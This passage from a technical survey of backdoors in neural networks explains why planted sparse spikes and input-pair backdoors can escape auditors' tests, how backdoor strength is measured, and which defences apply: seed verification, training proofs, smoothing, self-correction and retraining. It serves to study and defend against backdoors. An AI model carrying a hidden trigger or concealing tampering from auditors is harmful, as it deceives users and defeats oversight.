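Training changes a network's weights, and Eggen and colleagues call an analytical description of the trained weights an open problem. They cite studies in which trained weight matrices were far from random, with a few strong directions that reflect the data. An auditor who finds a strong sparse direction in such a network therefore cannot conclude that someone planted it.

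Ordinary learning can easily produce a spike of the size in the example. If 100 of 10,000 units learn to put an extra weight of 2.2 standard deviations on each of the same ten pixels, the variance along the corresponding direction rises by 0.01 × 10 × 2.2², or about 0.5. A first layer that detects edges or corners could contain many such directions.

An auditor who knows how the network was supposed to be trained could train 19 clean networks by the same recipe as a reference and compute the test statistic for all 20. If the suspect network is also clean, it has only a 5% chance of having the largest value. This method requires no theory of trained weights, but it takes 19 training runs, and even a harmless difference in the recipe could cause a false alarm.

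The comparison is simplest in the first layer, where each coordinate corresponds to the same input in every network. In deeper layers, the coordinates are the units of the previous layer, and their order can differ between networks. An auditor can still compare networks by their largest variance or largest eigenvalue, but not coordinate by coordinate. A sparse direction in a deeper layer also doesn't necessarily correspond to a trigger confined to a few pixels.

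A May 2026 paper claims a guarantee, based on sparse PCA, that no fast test can distinguish the weights of a backdoored pre-trained image classifier from trained weights with random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. Even if the guarantee holds, a fast test might still distinguish the backdoored weights from ordinary trained weights, which an auditor would usually compare them with.

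Any fast test that recognises the added noise would flag the backdoored network almost as often as it flags the noisy reference. For example, some networks have many weights that are exactly zero or lie on a coarse grid, and Gaussian noise would destroy both patterns. Finding the noise would not prove that there is a backdoor, because an honest developer might have added the noise. But an auditor could reasonably ask for an explanation, or for the weights from before the noise was added.

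Eggen and colleagues also consider trained networks. They conjecture, without proof, that auditors without access to a clean model cannot in practice distinguish clean from backdoored weights when both distributions are unknown. Not knowing the distributions makes it hard to calibrate a test, but it also prevents anyone from proving that all fast tests fail. The thresholds for sparse PCA do not establish whether the conjecture is true.

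### Hidden from fast tests or from all tests

The ReLU result concerns computational undetectability, which means that no fast test finds the spike, although exhaustive search may. Statistical undetectability is stronger and means that no test works at all, as happens with sparse spikes below the information limit. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove statistical undetectability for a different kind of backdoor, which gives the trainer pairs of distinct inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output.

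The result holds for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer has fixed Gaussian weights and far fewer units than inputs. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks is at most the square root of the first layer's width divided by its number of inputs. With 100 units and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.1, so the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test add up to at least about 0.9. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a fast test does nearly as well as this bound allows, so unlimited computing time would hardly help the auditor.

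Such a backdoor can leave no trace because honestly trained networks of this type contain similar pairs of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find these pairs quickly from the weights alone, but the malicious trainer knows some of them from the start. An auditor with unlimited time could find them in any such network, but they would not be evidence of tampering, because inspecting the weights cannot reveal whether the trainer knew any of them.

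### What an undetectable backdoor adds

Ordinary networks already make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples. A backdoor adds to this risk only if its owner can do something that others can't do as easily. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength as a ratio of what its owner achieves with the secret and the best that any fast algorithm achieves without it. The ratio is above 1 if the secret gives the owner an advantage.

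For one of the backdoors in the 2022 paper, this ratio is below 1, so someone without the secret can efficiently do better than its owner. That backdoor relies on lattice problems and a network of cosine functions, not on sparse PCA and ReLUs. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the 2022 paper doesn't analyse how well an attacker could do without the secret, so its undetectability proofs don't establish how much power the backdoors add. They prove that their own backdoor can give its owner an exponentially large advantage.

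Adversarial examples can be common even without a backdoor. Suppose inputs are 10,000 random bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. An inequality in the lecture notes of Choi and Wu (2026), *Backdoors in ML Models*, then implies that at least 99% of inputs are within about 300 bit changes of a misclassified input. The inequality does not show how to find the right bits, and it assumes that the bits are independent, which pixels are not.

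An auditor who can't rule out a backdoor can at least measure how small a change an ordinary attack needs. If the model already fails under tiny changes, proving that it has no backdoor would not make it safe. A backdoor that works with 25 changes could give its owner a real advantage over an ordinary attack, while one that needs 300 might add little.

### Responses that need no detection

A malicious trainer only has to tamper with the source of random numbers to plant a backdoor in the random ReLU network. The client can prevent this by choosing the random seed and checking that the first-layer weights match it. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, this means regenerating 100 million numbers, which takes seconds. The auditor doesn't need to solve sparse PCA, because any planted spike would make the weights differ from those the seed produces.

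If a network's weights change during training, the client has to verify the whole training run. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), another set of lecture notes, describes how an honest party could supply the randomness and the trainer could return a short cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs still require too much computation for large models. They also don't help against poisoned data, since a trainer can follow the procedure on data that contain a trigger.

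*Smoothing the input.* The client can add Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, run the model on all of them and take the most common answer. According to a theorem that Alam and Saalmann present for two-class models, if a share p of all noisy copies of a clean input receives the same label, this smoothed answer stays the same for every change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable. For p = 99%, R is about 2.3σ.

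For k = 25 and a = 3, the trigger's length a√k is 15, so the noise would need a standard deviation of 6.4 on every coordinate, which would overwhelm most images. For a = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 1.1 would be enough, though this is still slightly larger than the natural variation of each coordinate. Smoothing therefore offers the most protection against weak triggers, which are also the hardest to find in training data.

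The client also has to choose the noise level in advance. Choi and Wu warn that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade any fixed level, and that smoothing may reduce the model's quality. If the model is wrong throughout the neighbourhood of an input, the smoothed answer is wrong too.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the correct function has a known structure. Suppose that it is a polynomial of degree 2 over a finite number system, and that the model is wrong on at most one input in nine. To find the correct value at a particular input, the client can:

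1. Draw a random line through the input.
2. Query the model at three other points on the line.
3. Fit a quadratic polynomial to the three answers and read off its value at the original input.

Each queried point is uniformly random on its own, so all three answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the queries and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the attacker chose the input. The defence by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan mentioned earlier extends this idea to real numbers. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any comparable structure.

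A client can try to overwrite the backdoor by continuing to train the model on trusted data, but this is not guaranteed to work in general. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can prepare any network so that further gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it. Eggen and colleagues report that none of the defences they tried removed their backdoors without making the model unusable.

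Training a new model from scratch, with the client's own code and randomness, removes any backdoor that exists only in the old weights. For the random ReLU network, this takes little computation because the client only has to draw new weights and refit one threshold. For a large modern model, it takes as much computation as the training the client wanted to outsource. If the backdoor came from poisoned data, training on the same data could implant it again.
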